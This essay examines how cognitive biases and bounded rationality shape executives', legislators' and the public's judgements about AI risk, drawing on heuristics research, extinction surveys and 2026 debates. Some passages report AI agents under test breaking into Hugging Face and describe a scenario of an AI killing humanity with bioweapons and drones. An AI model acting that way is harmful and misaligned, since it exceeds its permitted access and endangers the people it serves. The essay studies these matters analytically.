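# Cognitive biases and bounded rationality in decisions about AI risk

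## What counts as a bias, and which decisions about AI are at stake

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the facts or the rules of probability. Bounded rationality is the wider idea that people and institutions have to decide with limited time, information and ability to calculate. Research on both began well before modern artificial intelligence, but it bears on AI because a fairly small number of executives, legislators and officials decide how companies build AI systems, when they release them and under what rules, often before anyone can measure how dangerous a system is. The possible harms range from misinformation and bad advice to catastrophes in which people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Errors of judgement can lead decision-makers to underestimate or overestimate such dangers. Overestimating them can also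 harm people, for example patients who wait longer for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

The decisions at stake are these:

- Training or releasing a system. The executives of a developer (a company that trains and releases the most capable AI systems) take this one, with advice from their own safety staff. With a newly trained model in hand, they choose between selling it to everyone, offering it to a few vetted customers first, and keeping it inside the company.

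- Passing a law. Legislators vote on it, and officials draft much of it and later enforce it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties in it take effect in stages over several years.

- Setting a safety threshold, the point at which extra precautions begin. Developers set many of these for themselves, and regulators set some. A common form is the if-then commitment: if a model proves able to give serious help with making a biological weapon, say, then the developer will not release it without certain safeguards.

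- Slowing down. One developer can postpone a launch, a government can order a halt, or several governments can agree on one. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading developers carried on, and companies and governments are still arguing over the question.

### Bounded rationality

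The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality as a correction to the economists' picture of choice, in which a decision-maker lists every option and every consequence, gives each consequence a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Simon objected that real problems seldom allow this, sometimes because nobody knows all the consequences and sometimes because the problem, though well defined, is too big to work through. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) gives the example of a traveller who wants the shortest round trip through n towns. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, and from 61 towns upward they outnumber the estimated atoms in the universe.

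According to Simon, people instead satisfice, a word he introduced in 1956 by joining "satisfy" and "suffice". They set a minimum standard, consider options in the order they turn up, and take the first that meets the standard instead of searching for the best one. A decision to release an AI model can easily take this form. No safety team can try every request that millions of users might make, so the team picks a set of tests and a pass mark, and the company releases the model once it passes. Nothing in this procedure is a bias, but whether it protects anyone depends on which tests the team chose, where it set the pass mark, and whether a mark that suited last year's model still suits a stronger one. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because explaining a decision requires looking at both.

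Others have since used Simon's term "bounded rationality" in two senses he did not intend. According to Gigerenzer, economists took it to mean finding the optimum under constraints, and bias researchers took it to mean irrationality.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick judgement from little information, often well and sometimes badly. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built a research programme on the errors that heuristics cause. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described three heuristics. People judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case (representativeness). They judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). They estimate a number by starting from whatever figure is at hand and adjusting it, usually too little (anchoring).

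Tversky and Kahneman drew an analogy with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object's outline looks, and this mostly works, but they tend to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them on clear days. The error is systematic because anyone who knows the weather can predict its direction.

Base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is, is the easiest bias to see in numbers. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, gives an example in which one person in ten has a disease, and a test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of the people who don't. Out of 100 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, while 9 of the 90 healthy people also test positive. Since 9 of the 18 people who test positive are ill, someone with a positive result has a 50% chance of being ill.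 Someone who neglects the base rate might put that chance at 90%.

The gap widens when the condition is rarer. Suppose a company uses an automatic monitor with the same two error rates to watch its AI agents, and the agents misbehave in one task in a hundred. Over 1,000 tasks, the monitor catches 9 of the 10 bad ones and raises false alarms on 99 of the 990 good ones, so 11 in 12 alarms are false. A supervisor who neglects the base rate will think the agents far more dangerous than they are. Where misbehaviour is common, a supervisor who neglects the base rate will instead be too reassured when the monitor raises no alarm.

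In the best-known experiment on base-rate neglect, participants read short descriptions of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. Swapping the proportions should have changed the answers a lot, but it changed them only a little. Later studies found that base rates had larger effects. Summing up two decades of such work in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) said that people generally underweight the base rates they are told but don't ignore them, which is a weaker claim than the name "neglect" suggests.

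### Gigerenzer's critique

Gigerenzer has argued for more than three decades that this research makes people look worse than they are. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that researchers used heuristics to make computers smart before the 1970s, and afterwards used them to explain why people are not smart.

Part of his case concerns how researchers put their questions. The disease problem is much easier when the figures are given as counts of people, which he calls natural frequencies, than when they are given as percentages. In one study, 160 gynaecologists received the percentages for a screening mammogram, and 21% correctly worked out the chance that a woman with a positive result has breast cancer. After training in how to turn percentages into counts, 87% did. A two-hour course took college students from 10% correct to 90%, and they were still at 90% three months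 later, which suggests that the error isn't built into the brain.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that counting does not always prevent errors. They cited an experiment in which participants guessed, over 250 trials and with immediate feedback, whether a patient had a rare disease (25% of cases) or a common one (75%). Afterwards the participants estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease, and answered as if the two diseases were equally common. The two sides' findings are more compatible than their quarrel suggests, because teaching people a method works even though they may not learn the frequencies from experience alone. An official can learn to read a monitor's alarm rate in an afternoon but may learn very little from months of watching alarms. The philosopher Peter Vranas, who tried to clear up misunderstandings on both sides, judged Gigerenzer's main point far less extreme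 than the position Kahneman and Tversky had attributed to him.

Gigerenzer also holds that shortcuts can beat elaborate calculation. A model with many adjustable parts, fitted to a few past cases, picks up chance features of those cases along with the real pattern, and then predicts new ones badly. A cruder rule that ignores most of the information may be somewhat off on average, but its predictions vary less from one batch of data to the next, so its total error can be smaller. In a tennis example from the *Behavioral Economics Guide 2016*, picking the winner by name recognition alone did as well as the official rankings or the seeding by Wimbledon's experts. Economists at the Bank of England, working with Gigerenzer's group on how much capital banks should hold, found that simple rules did better than complex models when data were limited and extreme losses were more common than a bell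 curve would imply. Gigerenzer calls himself a contestant in this dispute, not an observer, so his history of it warrants more skepticism than the tennis and banking results, which other people can check.

### When each view applies

Much of the disagreement depends on what a decision-maker can know. Gigerenzer uses "risk" only for situations where people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery, and "uncertainty" for situations where they cannot even list the outcomes. AI risk, in the everyday sense, includes both. Leonard Savage, the statistician who formulated the axioms of economists' theory of choice, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply them where unforeseen events can happen.

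Some questions about AI are close to a lottery in this respect. A company that has run its monitor on a million conversations and had people check a sample can estimate the rate of false alarms, and a manager who ignores that rate is making a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman's standards fit such cases well. Whether a system far more capable than any so far would escape human control is a different sort of question, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone their frequencies. For that question, a simple rule, such as never deploying a system that its operators cannot switch off, may be more useful than an elaborate probability estimate.

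The record of simple rules in tennis and banking doesn't by itself show that such rules would work for AI risk, though. Researchers could check those rules against results, but nobody can do that for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Under Gigerenzer's own programme, researchers must show that a rule suits the environment in which people use it, and they haven't shown this for unprecedented AI systems. Deep uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust a precise calculation, but only a weak reason to trust any particular rule of thumb.

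### What it takes to show a bias

To show that a judgement is biased, a critic needs a standard of correctness that applies to the problem. Researchers have sometimes used the wrong standard. Most people think that a series of coin flips is more likely to contain heads-heads-tails than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists long called this a fallacy, because any three given flips are equally likely to produce either. This reasoning holds for exactly three flips, but four flips have 16 equally likely sequences, of which four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads. Gigerenzer notes that the popular intuition is correct whenever someone watches more flips than the pattern contains, which is nearly always. He calls the habit of finding biases where there is only random error, or no error at all, the "bias bias".

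Most estimates about AI catastrophe cannot yet be checked against the truth, because nobody knows it, but they can sometimes be checked for consistency. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more probable, yet the analysts who judged it gave significantly higher figures. This inconsistency revealed an error before anyone knew what would happen in 1983. Estimates of when AI will reach some milestone can be checked in a similar way. If experts who have first heard an arbitrary date give answers closer to that date than experts who haven't,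 the date is influencing their answers, whatever the true answer is.

The error must also be systematic, meaning that someone could predict its direction. A 1978 study asked 39 students how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, and found that they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Writers on risk have cited it ever since to show that the public exaggerates small dangers. Gigerenzer replies that purely random error produces the same pattern. When guesses are noisy, the average guess is too high for a very rare cause and too low for a very common one, just as the sons of very tall fathers are on average shorter than their fathers. In a later replication, plotting the true numbers against the guesses, rather than the guesses against the true numbers, made people seem to underestimate rare causes instead. Gigerenzer is probably right about the overall pattern.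 But a follow-up that compared the errors with newspaper coverage found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, which are harder to explain by noise because random errors would not correlate with coverage.

Last, the critic has to rule out explanations other than bias. Suppose a developer releases a model after two weeks of testing and the model does serious harm. The managers may have been overconfident about how much they knew, which would be a bias. But they may instead have responded to an incentive, because the company earns more by being first and other people bear much of the damage. They may have lacked information, if the testers' worst result never reached them. Or they may have values by which the benefits were worth the harm, in which case they made no error of judgement, however strongly others object.

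These explanations call for different remedies. A law that makes the company pay for the damage might change an incentive, but a course in probability won't. An investigator can partly distinguish between the explanations by showing managers the missing result and seeing whether they change their minds, by showing the same evidence to people with no stake in the launch, or by asking for the probability of harm separately from how much the harm matters. Skipping this step can benefit the people under scrutiny. In 2010 Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article that suggested 17 cognitive biases as causes of the 2008 financial crisis. Gigerenzer recounts that in 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion for misleading investors, and the US Department of Justice said that the bank's conduct had contributed directly to the crisis.

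### How the subject reached AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to argue that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, applied this research to large-scale dangers. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he considered how each of more than a dozen biases would affect someone assessing a threat to the whole species. His premise was that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do it by mistake. He drew on experiments about floods, oil-soaked birds, clay embankments and the deadlines of student theses. He extrapolated from these to catastrophe but said little about how different the two are, so readers have to allow for that themselves.

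The chapter leans toward explaining why people underestimate extinction risk. Asked why so few people act if some extinction risk is real, Yudkowsky offers a long list of psychological reasons: they are too optimistic, they have no memory of an extinction, they watch films in which the world gets saved. The list leaves out the possibility that the risk is small, because the premise of the question is that the risk is real. He does describe errors that inflate danger, above all the pull of vivid and detailed scenarios, and uses his own forecast as an example. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, and by 2008 he thought the figure "complete gibberish".

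In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) extend the list to the people who build and govern AI. Under most of the paper's twenty headings, they discuss how the bias might distort views of AI's progress and dangers, how it might misdirect money and effort, and what could reduce it. They are more even-handed than Yudkowsky about whether biases lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger. A policymaker who keeps reading predictions of doom may come to think AI is more dangerous than it is, while one who keeps hearing companies call their products robustly tested may come to think it is safer. A few failures that engineers have already fixed may look like proof that AI is uncontrollable, and lead to precautions that block useful technology.

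Roy-Stang and Davies's paper is a literature review. They started from existing lists of biases, kept those that seemed relevant to AI, and dropped those with less convincing evidence or no clear example. They propose experiments but do not run them. One would ask people how likely it is that Meta will create artificial general intelligence this century, and how likely it is that anyone will, to see whether they rate the narrower event as more likely. Another would have people play a game alongside an AI partner that obeys them 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then rate how much control they had. Much of the evidence behind the review is solid in its own field, but its claims about developers and policymakers are predictions.

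### Why calling an opponent biased settles little

With twenty biases to choose from, anyone can find one that fits an opponent. A sceptic can say that people who fear AI have seen too many films about killer robots, and a worried researcher can say that sceptics expect tomorrow to resemble yesterday. Both may be right about each other's psychology, but neither has said anything about what AI systems can do. Yudkowsky closed his chapter by warning that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error. He gives the example of a novel about an asteroid that ends civilisation. A critic may call the novel a symptom of its author's anxieties, but finding the yearly probability of an impact requires studying astronomy.

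An accusation of bias is useful when a listener has only the accused person's word to go on. If a chief executive calls a model safe without offering evidence, a reason to think executives overrate their own products is also a reason to discount the claim. Once the company publishes its test results in enough detail for outsiders to examine, the executive's bias matters much less. The same applies to a campaigner who calls a model deadly.

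Yudkowsky advises looking for an opponent's factual errors first and, if there are none, asking why the psychology matters. He is especially wary of research on overconfidence because readers easily apply it to everyone but themselves, and end up slower to change their minds than if they had never heard of it. He wants a committee on a possible physics disaster to include someone who knows both the physics and the biases, because he doubts that a scholar of bias who can't read the equations could check the physicists' work.

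## Noticing a danger that has no precedent

A decision about AI risk begins when someone notices a possible danger and thinks it worth a closer look. People notice the dangers of fires and plane crashes largely through memory and accident records. There are no records of people losing control of an AI system more capable than themselves, so executives and officials have to rely on argument and imagination to notice that danger. The mental shortcuts that usually direct their attention can then lead them to take the danger too seriously or not seriously enough.

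### Memory, feeling and numbers

The availability heuristic mostly works because people meet common things more often and so recall examples more easily. It fails when something else makes the examples memorable. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1973, people listened to lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who compared the two groups, 80 wrongly said the famous group was larger.

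People who rely on the availability heuristic tend to overlook dangers that have never occurred, because they have no examples to recall. Yudkowsky gives the example of people on flood plains, who prepare for floods like the ones they remember and take fewer precautions against a big flood once a dam has stopped the small ones. But novels and films supply imagined examples, and someone who has seen many films about murderous robots may overestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because it is easy to picture. The heuristic could therefore lead people to underrate or overrate AI risk, and they will probably pay most attention to AI dangers that resemble something they have already seen.

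People often judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from one overall feeling about it, good or bad, which is called the affect heuristic. In an experiment by the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits came to rate its risks as lower, although the text said nothing about risks. Feelings also respond poorly to bare numbers. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they would support buying airport safety equipment, on a scale from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average, and equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6. The equipment that would save fewer people got more support, probably because 98% sounds nearly perfect, while few people have a sense of whether 150 is a lot.

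Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, applies the affect heuristic to AI. He imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and expects most of us would hold off. He thinks similar figures for AI cause less alarm because AI feels like a mildly helpful household tool. Wiggins writes about investment and offers no data. His comparison also overlooks that many readers may not believe the figure for AI, whereas they accept the nuclear figure because he stipulates it.

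Scope insensitivity means giving too little weight to the size of a problem. In the standard example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People told that 2,000 birds drowned each year offered $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the offer by only a tenth. Kahneman's explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and base their offer on that picture, which is the same whatever the number. Other studies have found that offers grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount.

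People who offer $80 for 2,000 birds may be naming what they can spare for a good cause, which isn't obviously a mistake. But the pattern is a serious problem for a regulator who has to divide a budget between AI harms, because a fault that could injure a thousand people and one that could injure a hundred million may both seem like "a disaster".

### How people judge human extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out whether people see extinction as different in kind from other disasters. People compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. They then judge which difference is greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The first difference is much larger if measured in deaths, but Parfit thought the second was greater because only extinction also takes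 away all future generations. He expected most people to disagree with him.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to members of the British and American public and to Oxford students, with 80% of people dying in the middle outcome. As Parfit had guessed, among participants who ranked the outcomes from no deaths as best to total extinction as worst, only a minority thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no one dying and 80% dying. The researchers describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants answered altered versions of the question.

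| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| With a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| With a very long and much better future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra and infertility versions were meant to reduce the influence of immediate suffering, and more people then gave weight to the loss of the species, though in the American sample the infertility result fell just short of statistical significance. The effect of the reminder is the most useful result for anyone who has to notice a danger. When British participants were reminded that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled.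 The reminder contained nothing surprising, so many of them had evidently not thought about the future until someone mentioned it.

It would be wrong to call the other half biased for keeping their answer after the reminder, because someone who cares mainly about people now alive can reasonably say that the first 80% of deaths matter most. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who work on reducing extinction risk, and most of them found extinction uniquely bad. Some of the disagreement between AI safety researchers and the public may therefore be about the value of future generations, which evidence about AI could not settle.

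Ordinary people also regard human extinction as a real possibility. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median was 6% in a survey of 80 specialists that they cite. In one of their American samples, 92% said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk, and 63% agreed that doing so should be the highest priority of governments and society.

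That last figure depended on asking about extinction alone. When another American sample ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The researchers also asked how probable extinction would have to be to deserve first place. The median American answer was 30%, six times the median estimate of the actual risk.

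They then tried to change people's minds. Half of a group of 1,000 Americans said how high the risk of everyone dying in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority, before giving their threshold for extinction. This comparison, which makes the size of extinction easier to grasp, cut the median extinction threshold from 20% to 9.5%. But when the same people divided limited resources between extinction and five ordinary issues, they gave extinction hardly more weight than the control group did (0.64 against 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3, a difference that could be due to chance). A 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change priorities either.

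Stated probabilities of extinction seem to have little to do with what people want done, and they are also unstable. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% median unless the wording of the question strongly affects the answers. A legislator who reads that voters put the risk at 5% can conclude little more than that they don't dismiss the idea.

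### Described odds and experienced odds

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a printed probability, or from their own experience, and they tend to act differently in the two cases. *Judgment under Uncertainty* did not deal with this difference, which researchers began to study systematically in the early 2000s. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives the example of a choice between a 10% chance of £10 and a certain £1, which are worth the same on average. People who read this description mostly choose the gamble, as if the win were more likely than it is, while people who learn the same odds by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes mostly choose the certain pound, as if the win were less likely than it is.

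*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that, for probabilities of 5% and lower, choices differ by an average of 13.3 percentage points depending on whether people learn about a risk from a description or from experience. A meta-analysis it cites found a gap of 18.7 points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options are risky.

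Part of the cause is that a small sample can miss a rare outcome. Someone who tries option A ten times has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of never seeing the £10, and cannot give weight to an outcome they haven't seen. People also lean on their most recent experiences, which rarely include a rare event. *Experience and rationality under risk* cautions that the gap is a difference in what people choose, and that it can arise without anyone mentally distorting a probability. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives vaccination as an example outside the laboratory. Parents who read about a rare side effect may overestimate its likelihood, while doctors who have given many vaccinations without trouble may underestimate it.

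Chatbot users are in the same position as the doctors. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 causes serious harm. A person who has had 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of having avoided such harm, and will probably conclude from experience that the product is safe. A developer with ten million such users would find that roughly 950,000 of them had been seriously harmed at least once.

Experience with current AI systems can mislead people about catastrophic risk even when the sample is large. A thousand pleasant conversations with today's chatbot are not a sample of what a far more capable system would do with access to laboratories or power grids, and a million more would not change that. Someone who finds those conversations reassuring about future systems is making a mistake, even if they estimate the chatbot's own failure rate perfectly.

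Researchers do not appear to have tested whether daily use of harmless chatbots makes people underrate rare or catastrophic AI risks. The closest evidence is a study cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which found that people more familiar with AI also trusted it more. But this correlation may exist because people who trust AI use it more. A proper test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for several weeks and others to go without, then compare the two groups' views of everyday and catastrophic risks.

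Until someone tests it, the idea rests on analogy and impressions. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) offers one such impression, that people began using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. Six months later they were talking about it again.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In response, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He added that the company was trying its best.

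SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post from October, presents these warnings alongside several polls. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI. 53% thought it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. A few days after the resignation, Public First asked 2,064 Americans for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. In all, 63% thought the risk was at least moderate, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. More people wanted to pause development (48%) than to continue it (31%).

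The blog post concludes that belief rose and behaviour did not change. The polls can't support the claim that belief rose, because their questions differed, and a person may see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. The evidence that behaviour did not change is also weaker than it looks. The post cites a London march of about 300 people, which its organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety, but the march took place in February, more than six months before the warnings. The post also notes that AI was missing from Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries, but AI wasn't among the sixteen topics Gallup offered, so nobody could choose it.

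Majorities did express great fear, yet no mass movement had appeared by mid-October. Coleman and colleagues' rankings would suggest this outcome, since their participants also endorsed extinction prevention in general but put health care first. But inaction is poor evidence of a bias. Their participants thought governments could do a lot about extinction risk (5.8 on a seven-point scale) and individual citizens could do rather little (3.0). Someone who holds that view can be frightened and stay at home without being inconsistent. Only about half of the people in the Politico poll believed that the AI leaders issuing warnings meant what they said, which gives the other half another reason to stay calm.

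Politicians were divided. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which they formally presented on the 23rd. Coxon resigned after the announcement, so the resignation can't have prompted the bill. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the AI race, and soon called the fears a hoax. Several company chiefs endorsed slower development.

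A backlash followed within days. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying online attacks on people who warn about AI, while acknowledging that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Both campaigns work through the availability heuristic. A politician who sees forty posts about doom, or forty about a conspiracy of doomsayers, learns very little about AI beyond how hard somebody is promoting the message.

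### Did the Hugging Face break-in change anything?

If people mainly notice dangers that have already happened, a real incident should get their attention more than a prediction would. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was recent and concrete, and it resembled the loss of control researchers had warned about.

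The hack by OpenAI's agents drew some attention. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recalls discussing a viral, "sci-fi" telling of it, and a listener scolding him for not speaking up for ordinary people terrified of AI. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). But a lawsuit over harm already done is a familiar response, and it doesn't show that officials began to look for harms that have not yet occurred.

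The main wave of alarm came in September, after one man's resignation, not in July. The break-in may have made people readier to react to the resignation, or public unease about the speed of AI progress may have been enough. The Sanders and Casar bill came after the break-in, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in caused it. Testing for an effect would require counting hearings, bills and official statements about loss of control before and after July, and comparing them with counts for AI topics the incident did not touch. No such comparison seems to exist.

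Wiggins had suggested that only an AI-related event that disrupted people's own lives, such as a long power cut or a serious data breach, would change how they felt. The break-in did not do that for most people. If he is right, policymakers who wait for public feeling to change will take precautions only after the public has been hurt.

### The charge that stories inflate the risk

The opposite worry is that AI catastrophe gets too much attention because it makes a good story. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He notes that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were years old and that journalists rarely asked where the claims came from. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says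 that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

In an essay on his website, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a probability assigned to an unprecedented disaster mostly reflects the assessor's own confidence. He expects such estimates to be too high, partly because of the availability bias and a general bias toward bad news, and partly because commentators who spread fear seem more serious than those who don't.

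Detailed scenarios also lead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional analysts made the same mistake when they rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break as more probable than a diplomatic break alone. Added detail makes a story more coherent and easier to imagine, and people mistake these qualities for probability.

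*AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much detail an AI scenario can carry. In one of its endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, sets them off with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Suppose a reader, with figures invented for the purpose of illustration, accepts these chances:

- 30% that an AI able to overpower humanity exists by 2030
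- 40% that such an AI, if it exists, sets out to kill everyone
- 50% that an AI with that aim uses biological weapons
- 20% that it triggers them with a spray

The first two lines give 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, for an AI that can overpower humanity and tries to kill everyone. All four give 1.2%. The full story is therefore less likely than the bare claim, even if a reader finds it more convincing, and adding the drones would lower the figure further. Even the bare claim does not entail extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and exceed humanity's ability to learn and respond.

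This is a good reason to distrust any particular script, but not to dismiss the whole category, because people also underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman described bets with coloured marbles. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red has a probability of 48%. Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a probability of 52%. Most people preferred the first bet to an even chance, and an even chance to the second. They overestimated the chance of seven successes in a row and underestimated the chance of at least one success in seven tries.

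Tversky and Kahneman noted that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor can fail if any one of its many essential parts fails. Each part is unlikely to fail, so people underestimate the chance that at least one will. They make the opposite error when an outcome needs many steps, overestimating the chance that every step will happen. Both errors could affect judgments about AI catastrophe, because each route to it needs many steps and there may be many routes. Critics of AI scenarios usually stress the steps, while worried researchers stress the routes. Psychological research doesn't show which error is larger here.

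### Pinker against Alexander

These arguments came together in Pinker's dispute with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward zingers over truth, and repeated his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). On 23 November, Pinker made his case at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which starts from the biological-weapons ending of *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity.

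One of Pinker's central claims is that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others. He says doom scenarios treat it as a single quantity that can grow from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine, whereas any real system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also calls the probabilities people give for doom "moods with decimal points", and sees an AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that appeared four days after the essay, reports these last two points.

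In his October letter, written before the essay, Alexander answers the claim about intelligence, which Pinker had already made in September. Alexander says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however one defines intelligence, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting, much as people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. He also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as getting two trophies plus one wrong, and doubted in 2023 that the models would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

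Alexander has a much stronger case on whether AI systems will keep getting more capable. If someone has repeatedly predicted that progress would stall and been wrong each time, policymakers have reason to discount his next prediction of a stall. But Pinker's point about experiment still holds. Mathematical proofs don't require laboratory work, as creating a new pathogen does, so an AI's success in mathematics doesn't show how quickly it could learn to do things in the physical world.

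The case for catastrophe also requires that a capable system act against people. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. According to Robbins, Alexander holds that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, and that people will hand power over to it. If they do, human control of the electricity supply offers little protection. This part of the dispute depends on how training shapes a system's goals and on what companies and governments choose to connect to AI.

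The remark about moods is fair, but it applies to very low estimates as much as to Alexander's range. No record of past AI catastrophes supports any of these figures, and two careful people can differ tenfold without either being able to show the other wrong. An official who rejects 25% as unfounded therefore has no grounds to plan as though 0.1% were established.

Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, judges Pinker the winner by two and a half points to one. She also notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated rather than banned. A regulator could act on that agreement without first deciding who is right about extinction.

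### Listing before ranking

A team looking for unprecedented dangers should write down the possible outcomes before anyone ranks them. The evidence comes from a study of car trouble, in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and removed several major causes from some copies. People with the shortened diagram should have moved the probability of the missing causes to the branch for "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics made the same error. Once a list looks complete, even experts hardly notice what it lacks, so it helps to have several people write lists separately before they compare them.

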